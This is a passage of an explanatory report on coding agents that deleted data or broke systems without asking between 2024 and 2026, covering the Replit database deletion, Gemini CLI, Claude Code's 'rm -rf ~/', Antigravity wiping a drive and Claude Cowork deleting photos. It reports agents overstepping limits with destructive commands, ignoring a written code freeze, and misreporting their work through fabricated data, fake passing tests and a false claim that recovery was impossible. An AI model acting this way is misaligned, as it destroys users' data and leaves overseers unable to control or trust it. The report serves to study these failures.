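# Coding agents that deleted data or broke production systems without asking, 2024 to 2026

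## What is a coding agent, and how can it delete data without asking?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands on a computer, reads the results and continues until it judges a software task done. The model itself only produces text. The program around it carries out the commands in that text, which lets the agent edit files, install software or change a database on a company's servers. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agents in the code editor Cursor and on the programming platform Replit all work this way.

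Between 2024 and 2026, users and companies reported incidents in which coding agents took destructive actions without asking first. A destructive action is a command that deletes or overwrites data or removes a running system, whether or not backups exist. Most public information about these incidents comes from the people who suffered the losses and the companies that sell the agents.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study that rebuilds reported incidents as experiments, uses "agent" for any program that lets a language model choose which tools to use and work with the results. A tool is a function that the program offers to the model, such as a web search. The most important tool for a coding agent is the shell, the text interface that people also use to give commands to an operating system. A shell command can do whatever the user's account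 can do, and it usually has no undo function.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The program first assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains standing instructions from the developer, a description of what the agent may do on this machine, the name of the current folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user, which returns control to the user. The message often reports that the work is complete, but Bolin notes that it may also be a follow-up question.

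This cycle doesn't require the model to consult anyone between commands. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. The model can ask the user a question at any step, but doing so halts the work.

The agent also uses the output of each command to choose the next one. It may respond to an error message by attempting a repair, or to a list of outdated programs by upgrading them. The work can drift away from the request this way, even though no single step looks like a change of plan.

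A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a session with many commands can fill it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction. If the shorter version omits an instruction from the start of the session, the model no longer sees that instruction in later steps.

### A worked case from 2024

Buck Shlegeris is chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2024 he was using his own agent, a program that let Anthropic's model Claude run shell commands and see their output. He asked whether it could log in as "buck" to the computer on his network that accepted connections over SSH, a standard way of operating one computer from another. That computer was his desktop, whose local address he did not know. He then walked away and forgot that the agent was running. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode,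 installs updates that the PC could never reboot from* reproduces his post about what happened next.

The agent found the machine and logged in. That completed the task, and a message to Shlegeris would have ended the loop, but the model produced more commands. The agent looked up the system's details and began upgrading several programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The installation program took a long time, so the agent investigated why. After the upgrade succeeded, the machine still did not have the new kernel, so the agent edited the configuration of GRUB, the program that starts the operating system. Each step after the login was a plausible response to the output before it, but none of them served the request.

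Shlegeris came back to his laptop after ten minutes. By his own account he was "amused enough to just let it continue", and the computer no longer started.

Shlegeris's post contains only a request to connect. Neowin, which quotes the post at length, wrote that he had initially asked the agent for routine administration, including updates to some software and changes to security settings. That would mean the agent overdid a job it had been given. The post deserves more weight because it is the first-hand source, and it makes the case clearer because nobody had asked for any upgrade. The program ran each command the model produced, as it was designed to, so the outcome can be explained without the programming error or misinterpreted command that Neowin suggests as the cause.

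The commands ran while Shlegeris was away, so his program probably did not wait for approval of each one. He bears part of the responsibility, since he could have stopped the agent when he returned. The post does not establish which change stopped the machine from starting, although the edit to GRUB is an obvious candidate. Its phrase "got impatient" describes a sequence of commands and is not evidence about the agent's state of mind.

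### Live systems, credentials and copies

In this case, the agent broke one computer, which belonged to the person who had started the agent. The same drift does far more damage on a system that other people depend on. Developers call the live system and its data "production" and normally keep it separate from development and test copies, where a mistake does little harm.

This separation can fail in ways that are hard for an agent to see while it works on a task. In Wang and colleagues' offline rebuild of the July 2025 Replit incident, the agent has to repair a search function in a demonstration application. The preview, test and production versions share one database, and the test suite recreates one of its tables on every run. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records, which are synthetic in the rebuild. The shared database is the hazard,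 meaning the feature of the environment that makes an ordinary step harmful.

The rebuild also places the agent under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the live system. Human teams sometimes back up a freeze with a technical lock. In the rebuild, the freeze is only text in the model's instructions, and the command that wipes the records still works.

To reach production, an agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that gives whoever holds it access to a system. The system generally cannot check whether the holder is the person it was issued to. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database. The agent in Cursor had found such a token, according to the explanation by PocketOS's founder, Crane, relayed by Slashdot. Developers can keep credentials out of an agent's reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent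 approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available only while it sets up the working environment and removes them before the agent starts.

A backup is a copy of data for use after a loss, and a rollback returns a system or database to an earlier saved state. Neither helps much if the command that deletes the data can also reach the saved copy. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reported that a single request to the company's hosting provider deleted the database and all backups at the storage-volume level. Program code is often better protected than data, because programmers record its history with a version control system such as Git. Codex's default sandbox makes the folder with this history read-only, but the history does not include the rows of a production database.

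### Sandboxes and approval prompts

A sandbox is a technical limit on which files, networks and systems the agent's commands can reach. An approval prompt is a request for permission that the surrounding software, not the model, shows before a command runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the two as separate controls that work together, with the approval policy determining when the agent must stop before crossing the sandbox's limit.

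As OpenAI described them before July 2026, the default settings for local work on a project under version control let Codex edit files and run commands in the project folder automatically. A prompt appears when Codex needs the network or tries to edit files outside the folder. A command that deletes files inside the folder can therefore run without a prompt. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode has a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the deletion command `rm` runs without a prompt in that mode as long as it stays inside the working folder.

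Users can switch off each control separately. An agent without approval prompts may still run in a sandbox, where it can damage the project but little else. In full access mode, the agent runs commands with the user's own rights and without approval prompts. In Codex, this mode also turns off the sandbox. OpenAI marks the combination as not recommended and gives its command-line option the alias "yolo". The closest equivalent in Claude Code is bypassPermissions mode, which still shows a prompt before a few dangerous deletions, such as deleting the user's entire home folder, unless the user disables those prompts too.

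A sandbox may not cover everything the agent can use. Codex applies its own sandbox to shell commands. Tools that other companies connect to the agent run outside it and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own limits. Codex always requires approval for a destructive call to one of these tools, but only if the tool's builder has labeled that call as destructive.

### What "without asking" can mean

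The vendors' documentation uses the word "ask" both for approval prompts and for questions from the model. Understanding the incidents requires telling the two apart. The surrounding software shows an approval prompt when its settings require one. Asking, as the word is used here, means the model itself stops and questions the user before acting.

A model can ask the user for permission even if every approval prompt is off, since a message to the user ends the loop under any setting. When Wang and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code without approval prompts in the Replit rebuild, both models asked for permission because of the code freeze. An approval prompt can also interrupt a command that the model was about to run without asking.

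In the simplest case, the model doesn't ask the user before acting. This happened in the Shlegeris case, and no setting had to fail for it to happen. Product design can make such questions rarer. In late November 2026, Claude Code usually started in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, reducing the number of prompts. Anthropic states that this mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude still asks when the user's request explicitly relies on it doing so. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety.

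If the user has turned off approval prompts, the software is following its settings when it runs a command without asking, so the missing prompt is not evidence about the model. The remaining safeguards are the sandbox, if there is one, and the model's own tendency to check with the user before acting. The section on what the agents had been told covers why people choose these settings.

A person may also approve a command without seeing what it will do. In the Replit rebuild, the command that wipes the records is `make test`, and a prompt with those two words doesn't show that a live database is involved. The user would have to know how the test suite works, and a user who knew that would probably have fixed it already. Some approvals also cover commands that the model has not yet written. When a user of Claude Code accepts a plan, for example, one of the options also switches the session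 to auto mode.

Finally, an agent may act after the user has told it to wait, either because it disobeys an instruction that is still in its context or because the instruction is no longer there. In the Replit incident, the user had told the agent many times to make no changes without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the production database. Wang and colleagues mention a case of a lost instruction involving OpenClaw, which is a personal assistant, not a coding agent. The user had told it only to suggest deletions, but the instruction disappeared when the assistant compacted its context, and it deleted more than 200 emails. Repeating the instruction at the start of the next session would not prevent it from being lost again partway through.

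One incident can combine several of these mechanisms, and a victim's post does not always reveal which of them were at work.

### The incidents at a glance

The table lists the main incidents. For those of 2025 and 2026, the last column names the section that covers recovery.

| Date | Product | What was lost | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shlegeris's own agent, with Claude | A desktop computer's ability to start | Not by the time of his post |
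| July 2025 | Replit's agent | Production database of the company SaaStr | See the section on Replit |
| 2025–26 | Amazon's Kiro | A cloud environment | See the section on live systems |
| 2025–26 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | A user's photos | See the section on file commands |
| 2025–26 | Claude Code | Production systems of DataTalks.Club | See the section on live systems |
| April 2026 | Cursor, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Production database and backups of PocketOS | See the section on live systems |
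| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Files of several users | See the section on GPT-5.6 |

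## What happened when Replit's agent deleted a production database during a code freeze?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent and wrote about it daily on X. Late on the eighth day, the app's production database turned out to be empty. The agent wrote that it had deleted the data without permission and that no rollback was possible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

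Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Most of the detail is less well supported because it comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the chat. The screenshots show what the agent wrote but are not a log of the commands it ran. The Stack, a technology news site, noted at the time that Lemkin had published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events.

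### The experiment and the first complaints

Lemkin is not a professional programmer. He wanted to find out whether he could build a commercial-quality app in 30 days by "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and having an AI model write the code. Replit advertised itself as the safest place to do this. The task was to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to the opening of a Fast Company article reproduced in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Both the app and the database were on Replit's platform. The agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. By the time of the deletion, Lemkin had apparently moved to Sonnet 4 because of cost and performance, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

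*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) gives a timeline, compiled from Lemkin's posts, that begins on July 10. The project started well, and Lemkin had a prototype within hours, but by July 12 he was spending about 80% of his time looking for bugs.

On July 13, day 4, the app stopped working. Lemkin complained that the agent had added invented people to the database and overwritten it "without asking". Gil adds in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that the agent produced fake reports and a second, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. So Lemkin knew four days before the deletion that the agent could write to his data without permission.

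Lemkin found more invented data on July 14 and worried that the agent kept overwriting his code. The next day he began to isolate each day's changes to protect what already worked. On July 16 the agent admitted that it had produced test results from hard-coded data, meaning values typed into the program in place of real ones, and called itself "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin was still enthusiastic. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. After three and a half days on the project, he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.

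Lemkin's mood changed on July 17. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his post saying that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". He complained that it covered up bugs with fake data and reports and gave false results for a unit test, an automatic check of one small part of a program. The word "lying" implies an intention that his posts can't establish. Programmers often use made-up data while they build something, but Lemkin complained that the agent presented such data as real.

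### What had Lemkin told the agent?

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and put it in writing. Replit's agent reads standing instructions from a file called replit.md. According to screenshots quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the file said "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing". The public knows this wording from the agent's replies, which quote the file.

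These directives cover changes of any kind and require the agent to stop and show its plan first, so there is very little doubt that they apply to a command that affects only the database. A freeze on code alone might have left some doubt.

Lemkin said in a LinkedIn video that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Many reports repeat this, but it is unclear what the warnings were about. In The Register's report, his remark that he had told it eleven times "not to do this" comes right after a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people. SaaStr's later account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, connects the warnings to the freeze. Lemkin may have meant both. The directives in replit.md are better evidence of what he had forbidden.

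No technical control enforced the freeze. SaaStr described enforcing a code freeze as "simply impossible within Replit's architecture", and Lemkin had noticed the problem before the deletion. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit that morning "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He and the agent rewrote the app's core pages the same day, so either the freeze began late in the day or Lemkin was approving changes while it was in force. The press reports do not give its start time.

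### The empty database and the command

Reports differ on whether the deletion happened on July 17 or July 18. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* reports that Lemkin described it on Thursday evening, July 17, while copies of his posts on news sites are dated Friday. Thursday evening in California is Friday in Europe and India, so both may be right. In his post for day 9, Lemkin wrote that the deletion happened at the end of the previous day.

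80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest transcription of the screenshots. In the earliest message, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in, "but now the database appears empty", and that something must have cleared the data since then. Lemkin posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database between sessions.

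The agent then wrote, "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked." It said that the database had appeared empty and that it had thought the command was safe because "Drizzle said 'No changes detected.'"

Npm runs scripts that a software project defines under short names, so the effect of `db:push` depended on the settings of Lemkin's project. Drizzle is a library that connects JavaScript programs to databases. Its push command compares the tables described in the code with those in the database, then alters the database to match the code, which can include dropping a table or column. If the two already match, it changes nothing.

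By its own account, the agent acted after its queries returned no records and a message indicated that the structure of the database was in order. It did not ask Lemkin first. It later wrote that he had immediately answered "No", "Stop" and "You didn't even ask", but by then it was too late. There is no mention of an approval prompt in the published accounts, and Lemkin asked afterwards whether it was acceptable for Replit to have no guardrails against deleting a production database.

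Lemkin then asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission "during a code and action freeze", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent answered yes and repeated most of his words, confessing to nothing that wasn't already in his question. It then listed its own failings and, at his request, rated the severity of what it had done at 95 out of 100. Its later messages grew more dramatic. Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* quotes it as writing "I panicked instead of thinking" and, of Lemkin's instruction always to ask permission, "And I ignored all of it."

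This account doesn't fully explain the deletion. The database already looked empty before the agent ran the command it identified as the cause, and a push that actually detects no changes doesn't delete anything.

Several explanations are possible. The queries may have returned nothing for another reason, such as a faulty connection, while the records were still in place, and the push could then have destroyed them. Or an earlier step may have emptied the tables and `db:push` did no further harm, in which case the agent confessed to the wrong command. The agent may also have composed a plausible story from whatever was left in the conversation. The section on agents' own accounts explains why such confessions are weak evidence.

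The remaining details do not settle whether the push deleted the data. Kicevski (2025), in *AI Coding Tool Deleted Entire Live Database During Code Freeze*, a report published on a small gaming site, relays a reply in which the agent said it had dropped all the production tables and replaced them with empty ones. A push could do that, but not if it detected no changes. In Fast Company's version, Lemkin returned to the project after declaring the freeze and found the records already gone, which fits an earlier cause better.

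A test run may have been an earlier cause. The Register reported that when Lemkin went back to work after the incident, he found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. Wang and colleagues put the hazard in the test suite when they recreated the incident in the laboratory. This is a reasonable guess about the original incident, but nobody has shown that a test emptied Lemkin's database on July 17.

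### What was lost?

Most reports give figures of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, which come from the agent's reply to Lemkin. SaaStr repeated them exactly in its own account, so it evidently accepted them. Fortune rounded them to more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent's description of the damage is less reliable. It wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", but Lemkin had started the app eight days earlier. 80 Level nevertheless reported as fact that he had spent months on the database. Some of the contacts may have been older than the app, but SaaStr says the project took nine days and more than 100 hours. heise online wrote that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but that is roughly SaaStr's figure for the whole project, and he presumably kept most of that work once the rollback had succeeded.

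It is also debatable how much anyone depended on this database. According to heise online, Lemkin said the data was real but the app was a demo. Runtime concluded that the incident had harmed no actual user data, and The Stack called "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project. The agent, however, had told Lemkin that the system was completely down and that users could not reach the platform. The database was technically live, since Replit served the published app from it, but there is little sign that any customers noticed.

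### How the data came back

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that there were no automatic backups, and that it "had destroyed all database versions". Lemkin believed this at first and wrote that he would never trust Replit again.

He tried the rollback anyway and wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". The Register dates this post to July 19, but LatestLY's copy is dated July 18, so the records were missing for between a few hours and two days.

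Replit had the rollback feature before the incident. The Stack found it in Replit's quick-start documentation, which lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. Masad also wrote that Replit had backups and a "one-click restore" for a project's entire state. Some reports, including Kicevski's, described the restore function as a later addition.

Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune and Gil credit Lemkin, while the Fast Company article credits Replit. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reports that Replit confirmed restoring the data from backup. Lemkin's own post suggests that he started the rollback and Replit's stored copies supplied the data, which would make these accounts compatible.

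Masad said the agent made the false claim because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr gives the same reason, and according to SFist, Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", the usual term for a model presenting something false as fact. Missing documents explain why the agent lacked information about the feature, but not why it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible instead of telling him that it didn't know.

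The agent's false claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have had no reason to try restoring the database. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he "would have challenged that" and found out the agent was wrong.

Some publications never reported the recovery. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback features and that "everything was lost". CPO Magazine described an AI "irrevocably deleting" all of the user's work.

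### Was there a cover-up?

In popular accounts, the agent deleted the database and then fabricated data to hide it. SFist wrote that the agent tried to cover up the incident "by fabricating reports and user data". Lemkin's words encouraged this reading. He wrote in the thread about the deletion, "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it", and SaaStr later said the agent had tried to conceal what it had done.

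The dates contradict most of this story. Lemkin began posting about the invented people and fake reports on July 13, and about the hard-coded test results on July 16. The deletion had not happened yet, so the agent cannot have produced them to hide it. The best-known detail, the 4,000 fictional people, comes from Lemkin's LinkedIn video, and The Register lists it among the agent's *other* errors, without a date. LatestLY mentioned it alongside the deletion, which may be how the two became one story. The story is also inconsistent, because the database would not have looked empty if the agent had filled it with invented people to disguise the loss.

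The apology letter was not part of a cover-up of the deletion either. Lemkin asked the agent to write it to the Replit team, and complained that it was "full of half truths" and left out the worst facts. But Tom's Hardware places the letter on day 8, before Lemkin discovered the deletion, and describes him as still fairly positive about Replit at the end of that day. The worst facts at that point were the fake data and the overwritten code.

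Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes Lemkin as saying, "It lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed." He noticed the problem only when a batch process failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. If the agent reported passing tests after it had emptied the database, it gave Lemkin false reassurance, and this is the best evidence for concealment. But tests that rely on hard-coded data, like those the agent had admitted to writing on July 16, can pass whether or not the database contains anything. The agent could have reported such results accurately and still misled him.

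The agent's first message about the empty database is also ambiguous. It told Lemkin that "something happened" to the data and did not mention any action of its own. It may have been evasive, or that may have been all it could tell from the queries it could see, particularly if an earlier step had caused the loss. But it did volunteer that the data was missing, which would be unusual in a cover-up. When Lemkin questioned it, it admitted everything he suggested, as well as things he had not raised.

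The agent's false statement about the rollback made the damage look worse than it was, whereas a cover-up would have made it look smaller. Lemkin was the only witness and his complaint deserves weight, but what he published supports a narrower charge, that the agent repeatedly gave him false information about its work before and after the deletion.

### Replit's first response

Masad contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday, July 18, and offered help. In a public reply dated July 20, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund. His reply is the strongest confirmation of the incident, because Replit could check its own records and had nothing to gain by admitting to a deletion that hadn't happened. Masad did not name the command that caused the deletion.

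He did address the condition that made the deletion possible. At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, as did Wang and colleagues' rebuild. In its account, SaaStr asked whether it was at fault and answered that it had never occurred to them that the databases would be the same. Professional programmers would normally have separated them, but Replit was selling to people who are not programmers and made that choice for them. Replit therefore bears most of the responsibility for the shared database, although Lemkin kept using the same setup after seeing the agent overwrite his data on day 4.

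Replit launched a beta of separate development and production databases on Monday, July 21. Its agent now reads production data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Production databases*. The section on what the developers changed covers these measures.

Lemkin, who had resumed work on July 19, responded to Masad's announcement with "Mega improvements - love it!" On July 20 he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and added that the agent had broken his freeze again "seconds after I posted this". Two days later he was still using Replit, partly because he knew it better than its competitors. But he warned others to find out exactly what data an agent can touch, "because they will touch it".

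Masad had also promised a postmortem to determine "exactly what happened". The public record does not appear to include a detailed postmortem, the log of commands from that evening, or the script behind `db:push`. Either the log or the script might show when the tables lost their records. Without them, the exact technical cause of the best-known incident of this kind is still inferred from the agent's own account.

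## How do routine file commands end in mass deletion?

Replit's agent worked on a database that Replit hosted, but many coding agents run on the user's own computer. There they rename folders, clear caches and remove old packages with short commands that programmers type every day. In five publicized cases between July 2025 and September 2026, users lost files when an agent carried out a routine task like these.

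A file dragged to the Trash on a Mac or the Recycle Bin in Windows normally stays there until the user empties it, but files deleted with `rm` on a Mac or `rmdir` in Windows never go there. The option `-r` makes `rm` delete a folder and everything inside it, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts and errors about missing files. Programmers usually combine the two as `rm -rf`. Recovery software can sometimes find the deleted data, but only if nothing has overwritten it.

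### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing Claude Code with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and to move the existing files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the file loss that followed to July 21, 2025, a few days after the Replit deletion.

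WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's post-mortem. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and carried on as if the folder existed. The next command was `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, according to frontpage's mirror of the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post. The asterisk stands for all the files in the current folder, and the two dots for the folder one level up. Some subfolders remained, so the agent tried to move them separately.

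Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves. The agent couldn't find the files either, and by then the working folder was empty. It wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically", and admitted to "gross incompetence". The agent said only that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently", but WinBuzzer reports as fact that the folder was never created.

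Gupta blamed the way Windows handles a missing destination. Suppose a folder holds a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and one command moves all three to `..\archive`, which does not exist. By his account, Windows treats "archive" as a new file name, so a.txt becomes "archive", b.txt replaces it, and c.txt replaces b.txt, leaving only the contents of c.txt.

The documentation for the two common Windows command shells, PowerShell and Command Prompt, doesn't describe this. In PowerShell, `move` is another name for the Move-Item command. Microsoft's *Move-Item* warns that if the destination folder is missing, the first file takes the folder's name and the command then reports an error because a file with that name already exists. In the example, a.txt would end up one level higher under the name "archive", while b.txt and c.txt would stay where they were.

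For Command Prompt, Gupta cited a Microsoft reference page that does not cover what happens when the destination is missing. According to the command's built-in help, which CodeProject reproduces, a user can give a new file name only when moving a single file. One Hacker News commenter wrote that moving several files therefore stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder and puts everything into it. All three files survive in either case. The behavior may vary by version, since an older O'Reilly manual mentions a prompt to confirm creating a directory.

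Gupta's result could happen if the agent moved the files one at a time. According to tldr's *move*, a short guide to the command, Command Prompt renames a single file when the target is not an existing folder. Command Prompt asks before overwriting a file, but Microsoft's page makes an exception for batch scripts, which are text files of commands that run in sequence. If such a script moved three files separately to the same missing folder, each later file would overwrite the one before it without a prompt. A commenter suggested that Gemini CLI might run its commands through a batch file, but the command in the thread moves all the files at once.

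| How the files move to the missing folder | What happens | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's explanation | Each file overwrites the one before | a.txt, b.txt |
| PowerShell, one command | a.txt takes the folder's name, the others stay | None |
| Command Prompt, one command | An error, or a new folder with all three files (commenters disagree) | None |
| Command Prompt, three commands in a batch script | Each file overwrites the one before | a.txt, b.txt |

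The shell the agent used is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database points to a record of the "full powershell conversation", but that phrase may only describe the window in which Gupta started Gemini CLI. The first move left subfolders behind, which suggests Command Prompt, where the asterisk matches only files, not folders.

Even if Gupta's explanation is right, one file should have survived under the missing folder's name. A commenter who looked for that file in the published output didn't find it, and called its absence "the smoking gun" against the explanation. Gupta had warned readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had written the analysis with the help of AI. The folder may have existed, with the agent looking for it in the wrong place, but then Gupta should have been able to find it. The accounts support only the conclusion that the agent moved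 files to a folder without confirming that the folder was there. Nobody has shown where the files went.

According to Gupta's post-mortem, the agent lacked a "read-after-write" check. After running `mkdir`, it should have listed the parent folder to confirm that the new folder was there. WinBuzzer does not say whether Gupta had approved each command, and it does not report that any files were recovered. The damage was small because he had set up a separate folder for his experiments.

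He ended his post by saying he was ready to pay for Claude, "an AI that doesn't accidentally delete my files". Several commenters replied that Claude Code had deleted theirs. One had asked it to remove a function, and it deleted the whole file. Three of the four later cases in this section involve Claude products, although that may only reflect how many people use them.

### A deletion list that ended in "~/"

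On December 8, 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped a Mac. According to the copy of the post in Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user had asked it to clean up the packages in an old repository, a project folder with its recorded history. The agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names look like ordinary project folders. The fourth is shorthand for the user's home directory, which on a Mac contains the desktop, documents, downloads and most program settings.

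The shell expands the shorthand before `rm` starts. It splits the line at the spaces into the command, its options and four targets. If a target begins with `~/`, the shell replaces the tilde with the path of the home directory, so for a user named Sam `~/` becomes `/Users/sam/`. `rm` receives only the finished list, so it handles the home directory in the same way as the other three folders. GPT-5.6's deletions in July 2026, which involved a related shorthand, `$HOME`, are covered in a separate section.

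Nobody has established why the agent put `~/` on an otherwise sensible list. One guess is that it meant to delete a folder in the project named "~". The shell treats a tilde inside quotation marks as an ordinary character, so a faulty script can create a folder with that name. An agent listing the project's contents would find the folder and might decide to delete it as clutter. If the agent then wrote the name without quotation marks, it would refer to the home directory.

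The explanation the user posted came from Claude, apparently in a separate conversation, since it refers to "the Claude Code instance" in the third person. Claude was reading a log that the user had supplied. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the explanation on his blog the next day: "I found the problem and it's really bad." The explanation is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession because the command it quotes is enough to explain the loss. However, the post shows the command only as Claude quoted it, so readers have to trust that Claude copied it correctly.

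The list of losses is less certain, because Claude deduced it from the command rather than from an inventory of what was missing. Claude wrote that the command "would wipe out" the desktop, documents, downloads, Keychain (where macOS stores passwords) and Claude's own login data. The user wrote of "so much work lost" and was still trying to find out whether any of it could be recovered.

The user's permission setting is also unknown. In *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a Hacker News thread that tamnd started, a commenter blamed the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off Claude Code's approval prompts, but did not show that the user had chosen it. An approval prompt would have displayed the whole command, but a user in a hurry could easily have approved it because the dangerous part is only two characters at the end of a plausible list.

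The agent could have tested the list without deleting anything by replacing `rm -rf` with `echo`, which only prints text. The shell would have expanded the same four targets, and the printed line would have ended with the full path of the home directory.

### Antigravity and the emptied drive

Antigravity is Google's code editor with built-in agents. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was using it to build an app for rating photos and sorting them into folders by rating. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* dates the incident to November 27, 2025, and reports that the command `rmdir /s /q d:\` ran.

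Windows Central reports that the user asked the agent to clear the cache of the app's server, which was necessary to restart it. A cache holds temporary files that a program can create again, so clearing one is normally harmless. The intended target was a folder inside the project, such as `.vite`, according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database. But the command targeted `d:\`, the top level of drive D, and the `/s` option extended the deletion to everything below it.

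The `/q` option also mattered because, without it, `rmdir /s` shows the path it is about to delete and waits for a yes or no. That prompt would have shown the drive. Agents have a practical reason to suppress such prompts, since a command waiting for an answer may hang until someone notices, but in this case suppressing the prompt removed the last safeguard Windows offered.

Fudzilla quotes the agent as writing that, because of `/q`, the command "bypassed the Recycle Bin and permanently deleted files". The files would have bypassed the Recycle Bin even without `/q`.

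The agent also wrote that the command "was critically mishandled by the system". The press report similarly attributes the wrong target to a path parsing error, and says this explanation came from logs the agent itself had reviewed. The model may have written `d:\` as the target, in which case Windows did what the command specified. Or it may have written the full path of the cache folder, and a misplaced quotation mark or similar fault cut the path short before `rmdir` ran. In that case, the agent's complaint would be partly fair. A record of both the model's text and the command Windows received would show which happened.

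Tassos was using Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking for approval. When he asked whether he had ever given permission to delete everything on the drive, the agent answered, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that", according to the AI Incident Database. He had not authorized wiping the drive, but he had asked for a deletion and chosen a setting that let the agent carry it out without his review, and Reddit users quickly criticized him for it. An approval prompt would have been more likely to prevent the loss here than in the other cases, because the command is short and the drive letter is its only target.

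Tassos tried to restore the drive's files with Recuva, a Windows recovery program, but told readers it would not recover any images, videos or other media. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating.

If the model wrote the wrong path, printing the target's full path before deleting it would have exposed the mistake. If the fault arose later, when Windows interpreted the command, the agent would have needed to catch it by first running a harmless command on the same path, such as `dir`, which lists a folder's contents. The listing would have shown the whole drive instead of a few cache files.

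### Claude Cowork, lost photos and empty placeholders

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, handles files by running the same commands a coding agent uses, though Anthropic doesn't sell it as one. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov wrote that he had asked it to organize his wife's desktop and that it had deleted about 15 years of family photos.

dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that Cowork did ask whether it could delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and that the user, Davidov, agreed. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent mistakenly deleted the photo folder instead of those files.

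Claude's own message describes a different mistake. According to Briefly's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, which excerpts the Futurism article, the message said that a script "ran rm -rf on what it thought was a separate empty folder" while reorganizing the photos. The folder was actually the existing "photos" directory, and it was full. On this account, Davidov's permission to delete Office files had little to do with the loss, because the photos were lost in a separate deletion that the agent did not ask about.

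A script can confuse two folders in this way on a Mac, because macOS by default treats "Photos" and "photos" as the same name. If the agent planned to move everything into a new "Photos" folder and then remove the old "photos", both steps would have affected the same folder. This is a guess about what happened to Davidov.

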